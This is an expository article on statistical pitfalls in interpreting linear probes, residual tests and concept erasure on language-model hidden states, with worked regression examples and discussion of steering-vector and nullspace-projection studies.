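# Interpreting linear probe and concept-erasure results after controlling for confounds

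## Probes, confounds and the three questions a residual test can address

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to predict a property of the network's input, such as the sentiment of a review. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Linear concept erasure transforms the activations until no linear classifier can predict a chosen property from them better than a constant guess. Researchers use both methods to study what language models represent, but the results of both can be confounded because properties of text rarely vary independently. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) reports that in BiasBios, a collection of short biographies, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. A probe that separates the two occupations may therefore do so partly by detecting gender.

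In this example, occupation is the target, the property the researcher wants the probe to measure. Gender is a nuisance, or confound, because it is correlated with occupation in the data and could produce the same probe result. Researchers commonly adjust for the nuisance, by regression or by removing a direction from the activations, and then test whether a signal remains. Any such test is called a residual test. A remaining signal can support quite different conclusions, depending on where the researcher made the adjustment and what they wanted to know.

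### From hidden states to scores

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To do this, it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at every layer for every token position. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) studies a model with 36 layers and 2,560 coordinates in each hidden state. To build a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, keeps the hidden state from one layer and one position (or an average over positions), and fits a linear model to predict the labels from these vectors.

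For a hidden state h with k coordinates, the probe computes

s(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ + b

and the number s(h) is the score. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b. In a regression probe the score is itself the prediction, while a classification probe with two classes converts the score into a probability. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, write out both kinds and take the weight vector of a regression probe, rescaled to length one, as the probe's direction. The score responds only to movement along that direction. With weights (2, −1) and b = 0, the state (3, 1) scores 5. Shifting it by (1, 2) leaves the score at 5, because that step runs at right angles to the weights. Shifting it by (2, −1) raises the score to 10.

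For a yes-or-no target, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two positives score 4 and 2 and two negatives score 3 and 1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Doubling every score or adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the AUROC, because it depends only on the ranking.

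The word "probe" in this sense goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared its classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. Alain and Bengio described probing as a way to ask whether information about some factor is present in a given part of a model. This is a modest question, since even the features of a network with random, untrained weights reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2% in their experiment on handwritten digits.

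Language researchers were doing similar work by then. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2022, traces the approach to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The survey mostly discusses the method's limits. An accuracy of 87.8 means little without a baseline and an upper bound. A flexible probe may memorise the labels, which researchers can check for with control tasks that use random labels. Results depend on the datasets used to train the model and the probe, and a probe can find only properties that someone chose in advance. Above all, the method is correlational, since the researcher fits the probe separately from the model and leaves the model's own task out of the analysis.

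A negative result is also weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe could not recover the property at the chosen place, a point *Excess Separability* (2026) takes from Belinkov. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case. Linear probes on a model of the board game Othello reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

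### Two perfect scores that measure different things

Klein uses a small example to show a subtler weakness of high accuracy. The target T and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1. In restaurant reviews, T might be whether the writer liked the service and N whether the writer liked the food. The example compares two scores, T and T + aN, where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, the four kinds of review get the following scores.

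| Service (T) | Food (N) | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every review with T = 1 above every review with T = 0, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if a writer revises only the sentence about the food, the first score doesn't change and the second changes by half a point. The AUROC is 1 for any a below 1, so the nuisance can have nearly as much weight as the target without lowering it. Testing on data in which T and N are uncorrelated doesn't distinguish the scores either, because both rank perfectly in any mixture of the four rows. The difference appears only when T is held fixed and N varies.

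Real scores are noisy, and a large nuisance component usually worsens performance, but Klein's measurements suggest that the loss can be too small to notice. On BiasBios, with training data in which gender and occupation agreed 90% of the time, 65 linear scores from one model were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC. Rewriting only the gender cues in a biography shifted these scores by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses.

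### Where a control enters

Researchers adjust for a nuisance using a control, which is either a measured variable, such as text length, or an estimated direction in the space of hidden states. They can include the control as a covariate in a regression that uses the probe's results, regress a variable out of the hidden states, or project a direction out of them.

To adjust for a confound with a covariate, the researcher enters the trained probe's unmodified scores into a regression alongside the control. *Scout Before You Route* (2026), which predicts how many tokens a model will use on a problem, fits log output length from the probe's prediction, from the problem's measured difficulty and its square, or from both together, and compares the fits on test problems. The same method applies to internal features that did not come from a probe. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge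 Preference Analysis* (2026), a logistic regression predicts which of two responses a model prefers from the sign of a feature's activation, with response length as the covariate.

This kind of analysis can also use accuracies instead of scores. *Geometric Stability* (2026) correlates a measure of how stable a representation is with how much probe performance varies, controlling for average probe accuracy. The correlation stays negative on all six image datasets, from −0.574 on EuroSAT to −0.073 on Flowers-102, but it is not statistically significant on two of them. In all these cases, the hidden states are unchanged, and the adjusted coefficient describes a relation among numbers the probe or feature has already produced.

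Researchers can instead control for a confound before fitting the probe, by adjusting the hidden states. Di Cicco tested whether hidden states at the end of a programming prompt, before the model has written any code, predict whether the code will pass its tests. Pass rate varied with prompt length, so length was an obvious confound. For each of the 2,560 hidden-state coordinates, Di Cicco fitted a linear regression on the number of prompt tokens, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on the residuals. Over 50 random splits of 444 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.881 for the raw hidden states and 0.842 for the residualized ones. Prompt length alone reached 0.657.

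Projection also changes the hidden states, but it requires a direction, whereas Di Cicco's method requires a measured length. If the unit vector u is the direction along which the nuisance varies, projecting it out replaces h with h − (u·h)u, where u·h is the dot product, and the new vector has no component along u. Klein estimated such directions from the difference in average hidden state between examples with and without the nuisance, within each target class, then projected them out and trained a logistic probe on the result. On BiasBios, the probe's AUROC was equivalent to that of an ordinary logistic probe, while the effect of gender edits on the score fell from 22% to 7% of the gap between the occupations.

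Regression subtracts an amount that depends on each example's measured control, while projection subtracts everything along u, including any part of the target that lies there. The two operations can therefore leave different residuals even when both are meant to remove the same nuisance.

### Three questions

Researchers use residual tests to address three questions:

- Can a probe decode the target from the hidden states beyond what the nuisance already predicts?
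- What does this particular score track in the input?
- Does the model use the property to produce its output?

Decodability beyond the nuisance depends on how well a newly trained probe can perform, so the natural test is to compare the probe with a predictor given only the nuisance. An impressive result can shrink under this comparison. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted whether an answer was correct only 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest baseline built from prompt features. Within the category of obscure questions, they did 2.5 points worse. One of the baselines was given the question's category, a strong cue because the share of correct answers was 62.2% in one category and 19.5% in another.

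Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison into a scale for R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction explains. The floor is the best R² attainable from a declared set of simple inputs, the ceiling is the best attainable from the full input, and the normalized result is

(probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tried this on small transformers that had learned to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the probe's R² for one statistic fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of the available range (78% before, 82% after), so the drop in R² does not by itself show that the representation got worse. Garg notes that the method does not test whether the model causally uses what the probe finds.

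A probe's score depends on one fixed set of weights, so the direct way to test what it tracks is to edit the input so that only the nuisance changes and see whether the score moves. Residualizing the hidden states does not test this, because a new probe is then trained. Di Cicco's result is good evidence that the hidden states carry information about correctness beyond the linear effect of prompt length, but it does not show how much the original probe (AUROC 0.881) depended on length. The drop of 0.039 does not measure that dependence either. In the restaurant example, removing N from the score T + 0.5N leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though N affected the original score.

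A probe score cannot show whether the model uses a property, even if the score depends only on that property, because use depends on what the model computes after the hidden state. Lee and colleagues note this distinction in an influential formulation of the linear representation hypothesis (roughly, that networks represent features as directions), which lists measuring a concept with a linear probe separately from changing it by adding a vector to the hidden state. Evidence of use has to come from interventions that change the hidden state, and the early ones that Belinkov reviews had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for grammatical number to adjust hidden states, which improved the model's performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech and found that removing an easily decoded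 property did not necessarily make the model much worse at language modelling.

Even before any test, it is more plausible that a model uses some properties than others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that the model's own computation determines whether it refuses a question or makes up an answer, so some internal state must carry that decision, whereas the correctness of an answer is a relation between the output and the world that the model need not represent at all. Even when a network does represent a variable, the probe may have found the wrong direction for it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that regression probes fitted without a penalty on large weights can decode a variable well while interventions along their directions fail to change it faithfully. Probes fitted with such a penalty came much closer to the directions found by an intervention-based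 search.

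## What a regression coefficient means once a control is partialled out

When a regression includes both a probe's scores and a control such as text length, the score's coefficient is a partial coefficient. People usually read it as the relation between the score and the outcome "holding length constant", even though the texts differed in length. A theorem about least squares gives this phrase an exact meaning and explains why several procedures that look like the same adjustment give different numbers.

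### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. When a researcher uses it to predict an outcome y from a predictor x and a control c, x's coefficient equals the slope from a two-step procedure, according to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. The researcher first regresses x on c and keeps the residual x̃, the part of x that c does not linearly predict. The researcher then regresses y on x̃ alone.

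The proof needs one fact, that least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every predictor in the regression that produced them. With all variables centred at zero, so that the constants drop out, the two fitted regressions are

y = bx + gc + e

x = dc + x̃

Here e is uncorrelated with x and c, and x̃ is uncorrelated with c. Taking the covariance of x̃ with both sides of the equation for y gives

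cov(x̃, y) = b·cov(x̃, x) + g·cov(x̃, c) + cov(x̃, e)

The term containing g is zero because x̃ and c are uncorrelated. The last term is zero because x̃ is a combination of x and c, neither of which is correlated with e. Finally, cov(x̃, x) = cov(x̃, x̃ + dc) = var(x̃). So b = cov(x̃, y) / var(x̃), which is the slope of y on x̃. The same argument works with many controls in place of c, as long as they do not predict x perfectly. Residualizing y on c too does not change b, because this subtracts a multiple of c from y, and x̃ is uncorrelated with c.

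Udny Yule derived an early version of the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem in 1907. Economists later disagreed about how to handle time trends in regression. Some removed the trend from each data series before fitting, while others added time as a predictor. To settle the dispute, Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved in 1933 that the two methods give identical coefficients for the other predictors. Michael Lovell extended the result to arbitrary sets of predictors in 1963.

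The theorem is an identity within one sample and requires no assumptions about distributions or causes. It does not hold exactly if the researcher estimates the first regression on training data and the second on test data. The two-step version also fails for logistic regression, which many probes use. However, if c stays in the logistic model, replacing x with x̃ does not change the coefficient.

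### A worked example

Let x be a probe's score for a text, c the text's length and y a human rating of its quality, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The score and length have a correlation of 0.8, and the ratings follow

y = 0.5x + 0.3c + noise

where the noise is unrelated to x and c and has variance 0.42. Regressing y on x alone gives a slope of 0.74, because texts that score one unit higher are also 0.8 units longer on average, and 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74. Regressing y on c alone gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70.

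The residual of x on c is x̃ = x − 0.8c, with variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Substituting x = x̃ + 0.8c into the equation for y gives y = 0.5x̃ + 0.7c + noise. The table compares this regression with others. In the table, c̃ is the residual of c on x, and ỹ is the residual of y on c.

| Regression | Coefficient of x or x̃ | Coefficient of c or c̃ |
|---|---|---|
| y on x | 0.74 | |
| y on c | | 0.70 |
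| y on x and c | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| y on x̃ and c | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| y on x and c̃ | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| y on x̃ and c̃ | 2.06 | 1.94 |
| ỹ on x̃ | 0.50 | |
| ỹ on x | 0.18 | |

Residualizing x against c leaves x's coefficient at 0.5, so it does not test x more strictly or cleanly than simply including c. It does raise c's coefficient from 0.3 to 0.7, because that coefficient now includes all the variation that c shares with x. A researcher who residualizes the score and then reports that length has an effect of 0.7 "after controlling for the score" is mistaken, because 0.7 is the slope of y on length with the score left out.

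This mistake was common enough in psycholinguistics that Wurm and Fisicaro (2014) wrote an article about it, *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*. They found at least a dozen papers from 2012 in three leading journals that residualized predictors, often to establish a "true" or "unique" effect. They then reanalysed the times that ten people took to read seven sentences. The number of words in a sentence and the number of new arguments (roughly, newly introduced participants or things) were correlated at 0.696. With both predictors in the model, each word added 0.317 seconds and each new argument added 0.664 seconds, though the effect of new arguments was not statistically significant. After they residualized word count against new arguments, the coefficient for word count and its standard error did not change. The coefficient for new arguments rose to 1.512, exactly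 its value when it was the only predictor, and its standard error fell from 0.424 to 0.305. Wurm and Fisicaro write that this result "controls for nothing", yet it looks far more significant than the properly adjusted one.

Residualizing both predictors against each other is worse. In the example, the residuals x̃ and c̃ have a correlation of −0.8, which is as strong as the correlation between the original predictors but has the opposite sign. The coefficients of 2.06 and 1.94 are for these residuals, which are not the variables of interest.

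The last row of the table shows what happens when a researcher removes length from the ratings but not from the scores. The residualized rating is ỹ = 0.5x̃ + noise, so only the x̃ part of the score can predict it. Because x̃ makes up only 36% of the variance of x, the slope shrinks to 0.5 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.18. If the correlation between score and length were 0.95, the slope would be 0.05. A researcher could easily take a slope this small as evidence that the probe has almost no relation to quality beyond length, even though the partial coefficient is 0.5 in both cases.

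### What the residual measures

The correct coefficient, 0.5, still describes x̃ rather than x. Following Vanhove (2021), *Collinearity isn’t a disease that needs curing*, we can read it as the difference in average outcome, according to the model, between two large groups of observations that differ by one unit in x and have the same value of c. If few pairs of real texts meet both conditions, the coefficient describes an unusual comparison.

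In the example, x̃ has a correlation of 0.6 with x, so the two share 36% of their variance. *Important considerations in using statistical procedures to control for nuisance variables* recommends reporting this share, because if it is small, the original and residualized predictors may no longer measure the same thing. Wurm and Fisicaro describe data from the National Basketball Association in which taller players get more rebounds, but the relation disappears after adjusting for weight. Height and weight are so closely related that it is hard to say what "height without weight" is, and the adjusted result does not show that height is irrelevant to rebounding.

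Partialling out a control can change what a variable represents. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, used data from 696 prison inmates and three measures of psychopathy and aggression, and found that raw and residualized scores bore little resemblance to each other. They think the most underappreciated danger of partialling is that it is hard to know what a residualized variable represents. Experts don't seem to have reliable intuitions about this. *Perils of partialing*, a separate and more recent study, asked experts to predict how pairs of related conditions, such as anxiety and depression, would correlate with personality traits after the researchers removed what each pair had in common. The experts predicted these correlations poorly.

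The same problem applies to outcomes. *Validity of a Residualized Dependent Variable After Pretest Covariance Adjustments* (2015) points out that the variance left in an outcome after adjustment may not have the same meaning as the original outcome. A "length-adjusted quality rating" and a "length-adjusted probe score" are both new variables, and researchers need separate evidence of what each one measures to interpret it.

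### Partial correlation and shared variance

A partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between two residuals, x̃ and ỹ. It can be calculated from three simple correlations:

r(x, y | c) = [r(x, y) − r(x, c)·r(y, c)] / √[(1 − r(x, c)²)(1 − r(y, c)²)]

In the example, the partial correlation is (0.74 − 0.8 × 0.70) / √(0.36 × 0.51), or 0.42. It always has the same sign as the partial coefficient, but the coefficient of 0.5 is in rating units per unit of score, while the correlation of 0.42 measures how tightly the residuals follow a line. Doubling the noise in the ratings would lower the correlation but leave the expected coefficient unchanged.

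Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, used partial correlations to examine what linear probes for numbers respond to. They trained regression probes on the hidden states of several language models to predict facts about people, such as birth year and career start year, which are strongly correlated. For each probe, they computed "fidelity", the correlation between its predictions and the attribute it was trained on, controlling for the other attribute, and "contamination", the correlation between its predictions and the other attribute, controlling for the trained one.

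In Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year probe had a peak fidelity above 0.3 and contamination below 0.2, while the career-start probe had fidelity below 0.2 and contamination above 0.4. The career-start probe's predictions therefore still correlated with birth year among people who began their careers in the same year. The simple correlations did not show this difference between the probes, because either probe could predict either year fairly well. However, the low fidelity figures should be interpreted with caution, because two strongly correlated years leave little separate variation for a partial correlation to detect.

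Explained variance can be divided similarly. In the worked example, the score and length together explain 58% of the variance in y. Length alone explains 49%, so adding the score contributes 9 percentage points, its unique share. The score alone explains 54.8%, so the unique share of length is 3.2 points. The remaining 45.8 points are shared, meaning either predictor could account for them. Wurm and Fisicaro illustrate this shared variance as the overlap between two circles, which a regression with both predictors assigns to neither one.

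A researcher who reports only that the probe "adds 9 points beyond length" has entered length first and so credited it with all 45.8 shared points. If the probe score were entered first, length would add only 3.2 points. Choosing to credit a known nuisance variable with the shared points is often sensible, but the 9 points are then a lower bound on what the score could explain by itself, not an estimate of how much of its predictive power came from length.

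### Suppression and changes of sign

Adjusting for a control can strengthen a relation. Suppose a probe's score is s = t + l, where t is a text's quality, l is its length, and the two are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The outcome y is t. Regressing y on s gives a slope of 0.5, because half the score's variance comes from length. Adding length to the regression gives y = s − l exactly, so the score's coefficient rises to 1 and length gets a coefficient of −1, even though length is uncorrelated with quality.

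Statisticians call this suppression. Length improves the prediction by cancelling the part of the score that is unrelated to the outcome, and its negative coefficient isn't evidence that long texts are worse. Explained variance also can't be drawn as overlapping circles here, because the overlap would be negative. The score alone explains 50% of the variance, length alone explains none, and together they explain all of it, so the unique shares are 100% for the score and 50% for length, and the "shared" part is −50%. Farmus (2019) reviewed 80 psychology articles and fitted 925 models to a clinical data set, all involving measurements before and after some interval, and found suppression in about 20% of cases in both.

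Sign reversals follow from the formula for a standardized partial coefficient,

b = [r(x, y) − r(x, c)·r(c, y)] / (1 − r(x, c)²)

When all the correlations are positive, b, the coefficient on x controlling for c, is negative whenever r(x, c)·r(c, y) exceeds r(x, y). Wurm and Fisicaro simulated an outcome that had correlations of 0.32 and 0.22 with two predictors. The weaker predictor's coefficient becomes negative once the correlation between the predictors exceeds 0.688. The coefficient was −0.046 when that correlation was 0.75, and the formula gives −0.86 at 0.95.

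They also describe a study of language learning in which Ambridge and colleagues (2012) suspected that a quirk of residualization had changed a predictor's coefficients. In three age groups, the coefficients were −0.27, −0.28 and 0.00 when it was the only predictor, and +0.28, +0.17 and +0.60 after the researchers had residualized it and added a second predictor. But residualizing a predictor cannot change its coefficient in the model with both predictors, so the changes must have come from adding the second predictor.

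Vanhove points out that the underlying equation has to change each time a simulation raises the correlation between the predictors but keeps their correlations with the outcome fixed. If the equation stays at y = 0.5x + 0.3c + noise, a stronger correlation between x and c makes the estimates less certain but does not push either true coefficient towards zero or reverse its sign.

### Collinearity and precision

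Predictors are collinear when one of them is close to a linear combination of others. For two predictors, the standard error of x's coefficient is approximately the standard deviation of the noise divided by the product of √n and the standard deviation of x̃. With 100 texts and the noise in the worked example, the standard error would be 0.065 if the score and length were uncorrelated, 0.108 if their correlation were 0.8, and 0.33 if it were 0.98. At 0.98, a 95% confidence interval centred on the true coefficient of 0.5 would run from about −0.14 to 1.14.

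The variance inflation factor measures the same loss. Allison (2012), in *When Can You Safely Ignore Multicollinearity?*, describes it as the most widely used diagnostic for multicollinearity. It equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² comes from regressing one predictor on the others. In the example it is 2.8, so a researcher needs 2.8 times as many texts to estimate the coefficient as precisely as if the predictors were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.98, the factor is about 25.

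Vanhove drew 10,000 samples of 50 observations with predictors correlated at 0.98. Individual estimates varied widely and often had the wrong sign, but they were right on average, and the wider confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should. In one data set of this kind, neither coefficient was significant, although the model as a whole clearly was (p = 0.001). The data were sufficient to show that the two predictors together were related to the outcome, but not to separate their individual contributions. For the same reason, a probe score that loses significance when length is added to the regression may still be related to the outcome.

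York (2012), quoted by Vanhove, lists three remedies: finding or creating conditions in which the predictors are less correlated, collecting more data, or adding another variable that explains some of the noise in the outcome. Residualizing is not among them because, York writes, "no statistical procedure can actually produce more information than exists in the data".

Winship and Western (2016) argue that collinearity also magnifies small errors in the model. Suppose an unmeasured influence on the ratings gives the noise a covariance of 0.05 with the score and none with length. If score and length have a correlation of 0.8, the score's coefficient is too high by 0.05 / 0.36, or 0.14. At a correlation of 0.98, it is too high by 1.26, and length's coefficient is too low by 1.24. Collecting more texts does not reduce these errors.

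### Confounders, mediators and colliders

So far the coefficients have described associations. Whether adjustment brings a coefficient closer to a causal effect depends on how the control is causally related to the other two variables, which we can't determine from the regression output.

Suppose x is now the number of concrete examples in a text, and we want to know how much adding examples raises the quality rating y. Three different variables could each be c and produce the same correlations as in the worked example.

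| Role of c | Possible variable | Effect of x on y | What the adjusted 0.50 represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder: c affects x and y | The writer's effort | 0.50 | The effect of x |
| Mediator: x affects c, which affects y | The text's length | 0.74 | Only the part of the effect that bypasses length |
| Collider: x and y both affect c | The number of readers who share the text | 0.74 | A biased estimate |

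A confounder is a common cause of the predictor and the outcome. Writers who put in more effort give more examples and improve the text in other ways, so the simple slope of 0.74 overstates the effect of examples by 0.24. Adjusting for effort removes this bias, provided the researcher has measured effort accurately and has not left out another common cause.

Length would be a mediator if adding examples made the text longer and raters rewarded longer texts. The total effect of adding examples would then be 0.5 directly plus 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 through length. Adjusting for length removes the 0.24, which is appropriate only if the researcher wants the direct effect rather than the total effect.

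A collider is a common effect of two variables. If y = 0.74x + noise and the number of shares is approximately 0.62x + 0.24y + noise, the three correlations are again 0.74, 0.70 and 0.80, but adjusting for shares now makes a correct estimate wrong. The bias is easier to see when x and y are unrelated. If c is the sum of x, y and independent noise, all with variance 1, regressing y on x and c gives x a coefficient of −0.5. Similarly, among texts with the same number of shares, those with fewer examples must on average have more of something else that attracts shares, such as a higher rating. Selecting data can have the same effect as adding a control, for instance when a researcher analyses only widely shared texts.

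The control's own coefficient has to be interpreted differently. If effort is the confounder, its total effect on the rating is 0.7, part of which comes through the examples that effort produces. The regression's coefficient of 0.3 for effort excludes that part, so a regression that correctly estimates the effect of x can still capture only part of the effect of c.

Some textual properties cannot vary separately, which adds a practical difficulty. Vanhove gives the example of a regression on a text's total number of words, its number of distinct words and the ratio between the two. Software will estimate a coefficient for each, but a writer cannot change the total while keeping the other two the same.

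### Linear accuracy and steering success

These issues combine in a study of steering in language models. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's hidden states to change its output. It works at some layers and not at others, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to predict which. The predictor, linear accuracy, requires no trained probe. Billa takes the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into next-token scores, applies it to the hidden state at an earlier layer, and counts how often the correct token gets the highest score.

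The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B and five families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies. For each family, Billa chose a target answer, such as "Spanish" in geography, and subtracted the average hidden state of the other prompts from that of the prompts with the target answer. Steering success was the change in the target token's probability when Billa added this difference to the other prompts' hidden states at a given layer. The five families and the model's 26 layers gave 130 pairs of values, and the rank correlation between linear accuracy and steering success was 0.777.

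Both quantities rise with depth, so depth is an obvious confound. The architecture fixes each layer's number in advance, so layer number cannot be a mediator or a collider here, and adjusting for it is appropriate. The partial correlation given layer number was 0.507 (reported p < 10⁻⁹). The drop from 0.777 to 0.507 does not measure the contribution of depth, because 0.777 is a rank correlation and 0.507 is a Pearson correlation. Within families, the partial correlation ranged from 0.869 for sequences to 0.372 for geography, and only the geography result was not significant (p = 0.067).

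However, the adjustment removes only a straight-line trend, and the rise with depth is far from straight. All five families have zero linear accuracy in layers 0–15. Arithmetic accuracy stays at zero through layer 19, then reaches 0.264 at layer 21 and 0.686 at layer 23. The correlation between these arithmetic values and layer number is 0.67, so a straight line accounts for 45% of their variance and leaves 55% in the residuals. If steering success rose late in the same way for some unrelated reason, its residuals would have the same bend, and the partial correlation would be high even if depth explained everything. We should therefore expect some positive partial correlation between any two quantities that stay near zero for most of the network and increase towards the end.

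The p-value has a different weakness. It is calculated as if the 130 pairs were independent, but each layer's hidden state is the previous one plus an update, so neighbouring layers tend to give similar values. This makes large correlations more likely to arise by chance, though it does not by itself bias the correlation. If two series have the same correlation ρ between neighbouring values, a standard approximation is to multiply the sample size by (1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²). If ρ were 0.8 in the residuals, the 130 pairs would count as about 29 independent ones and the p-value would be about 0.006. If ρ were 0.9, they would count as about 14 and the p-value would be about 0.08. Billa does not report ρ, so these figures only illustrate how much the p-value depends on the assumption of independence.

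Billa also ran a permutation test, which shuffled the steering results among the layers within each family 10,000 times. No shuffle produced a rank correlation as high as 0.777, giving p < 10⁻⁴. But the test did not adjust for depth. Shuffling destroys both the trend with depth and the similarity between neighbouring layers, so two unrelated quantities that both increased smoothly with depth would easily pass the test. Billa acknowledges the loss of similarity between layers and relies on the partial correlation to deal with it. However, subtracting a linear trend does not make the residuals independent, so neither test provides a reliable p-value for a relation beyond what depth explains.

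Changing the design, York's first remedy, produced stronger evidence. Across the original families, which differed in number of possible answers and prompt format, the rank correlation with steerability was only 0.18. Billa then built 25 new families with two answers each, balanced groups and consistent templates. In the 24 analysed, the highest linear accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect at any layer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Each family contributes one data point, so the similarity of neighbouring layers does not inflate the sample. Part of the relation comes from families where both values are close to zero. Among families with linear accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

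*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) is a similar study of six models and 38 data sets, with a more flexible control for depth. Each layer has its own indicator variable, which removes average differences between layers even if they don't follow a straight line. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the average hidden states of desired and undesired answers divided by the variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.74 whether the adjustment was for layer or for data set. Another predictor, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many dimensions the differences between paired hidden states occupy. Its correlation with steerability was 0.33 after adjustment for data set but only 0.07 after adjustment for layer, which suggests that the correlation mostly reflected depth.

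Bhattarai and Alhanai describe correlating their metrics with the residuals of a regression on the indicators. If they residualized only steerability and not the metrics, their Pearson figures are no higher than the true partial correlations, for the same reason that residualizing only y gave 0.18 in the worked example. They also adjusted for layer and data set separately, so a combination of the two could still explain some of the relation. Because they measured the signal-to-noise ratio but did not manipulate it, they caution that an unknown third variable could produce both a high ratio and successful steering.

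## What projecting out a direction removes and what it leaves

Orthogonal projection removes the component of a hidden state h along a chosen direction w. For a w of any length, the formula is

Ph = h − w(w·h)/(w·w)

The matrix P maps w to zero and leaves every vector orthogonal to w unchanged. Its kernel, the set of all vectors it maps to zero, is the line spanned by w.

After projection, a new probe can reproduce any score whose weights are at right angles to the kernel, but no others. This is because a probe with weights a gives a projected state the score a·Ph. A probe with weights Pᵀa, where Pᵀ is the transpose of P, gives the original state the same score, and Pᵀa is always at right angles to the kernel. The result therefore depends on which direction the researcher removes. Two obvious candidates, which usually differ, are the weights of a probe for the nuisance and the difference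 between the average hidden states of examples with and without it.

### Why a probe's weights differ from the difference in means

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains the difference between forward and backward models in the context of decoding brain recordings. A forward model describes how an underlying signal produces the measurements, while a backward model recovers the signal from them. A probe is a backward model, and its weights have to cancel noise as well as pick up the signal. A coordinate that contains no signal can therefore get a large weight, as text length did in the suppression example.

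*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, gives a small example in which one measurement equals Y − noise and another equals the same noise. Their sum is exactly Y, so the best predictor weights each by 1.

Haufe and colleagues remedy this by multiplying the weights, w, by the covariance matrix of the data, Σ. Apart from scale, each entry of Σw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the example the score is Y, so the first entry is the variance of Y and the second is zero. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this transformation to decoders of magnetic brain recordings.

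For a least-squares probe, the transformation gives exactly the direction of the difference in means. Let c be the list of covariances between the coordinates of h and the property. The fitted weights are w = Σ⁻¹c, so Σw = c, and for a yes-no property c is the difference between the two class means multiplied by the property's variance. A penalty on large weights also turns w towards c. It changes the weights to (Σ + λI)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix, and when λ is large, Σ has little effect on their direction. This may partly explain why penalized probes in *Pretty Linear Liars* came closer to the directions found by intervention.

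Suppose a researcher tries to remove Y from the two measurements by projecting out the probe's weights, (1, 1). This leaves the difference between the measurements, Y − 2 × noise. If Y and the noise have equal variance, the difference has a correlation of 0.45 with Y, so a new probe still explains 20% of Y's variance. Projecting out the pattern (1, 0) instead leaves only the second measurement, which is noise and can't predict Y.

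### Iterative nullspace projection

One response to this problem is to keep removing probe directions until none is left. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property.
2. Project its weight vector out of the data.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected data, project out its weights, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the majority class.

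Each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones. For a yes-no property, n rounds therefore produce the single projection

P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ/(w₁·w₁) − … − wₙwₙᵀ/(wₙ·wₙ)

and remove n dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings. They took the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral ones, measuring a word's bias by its projection on a single direction, the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Before INLP, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the "gender subspace".

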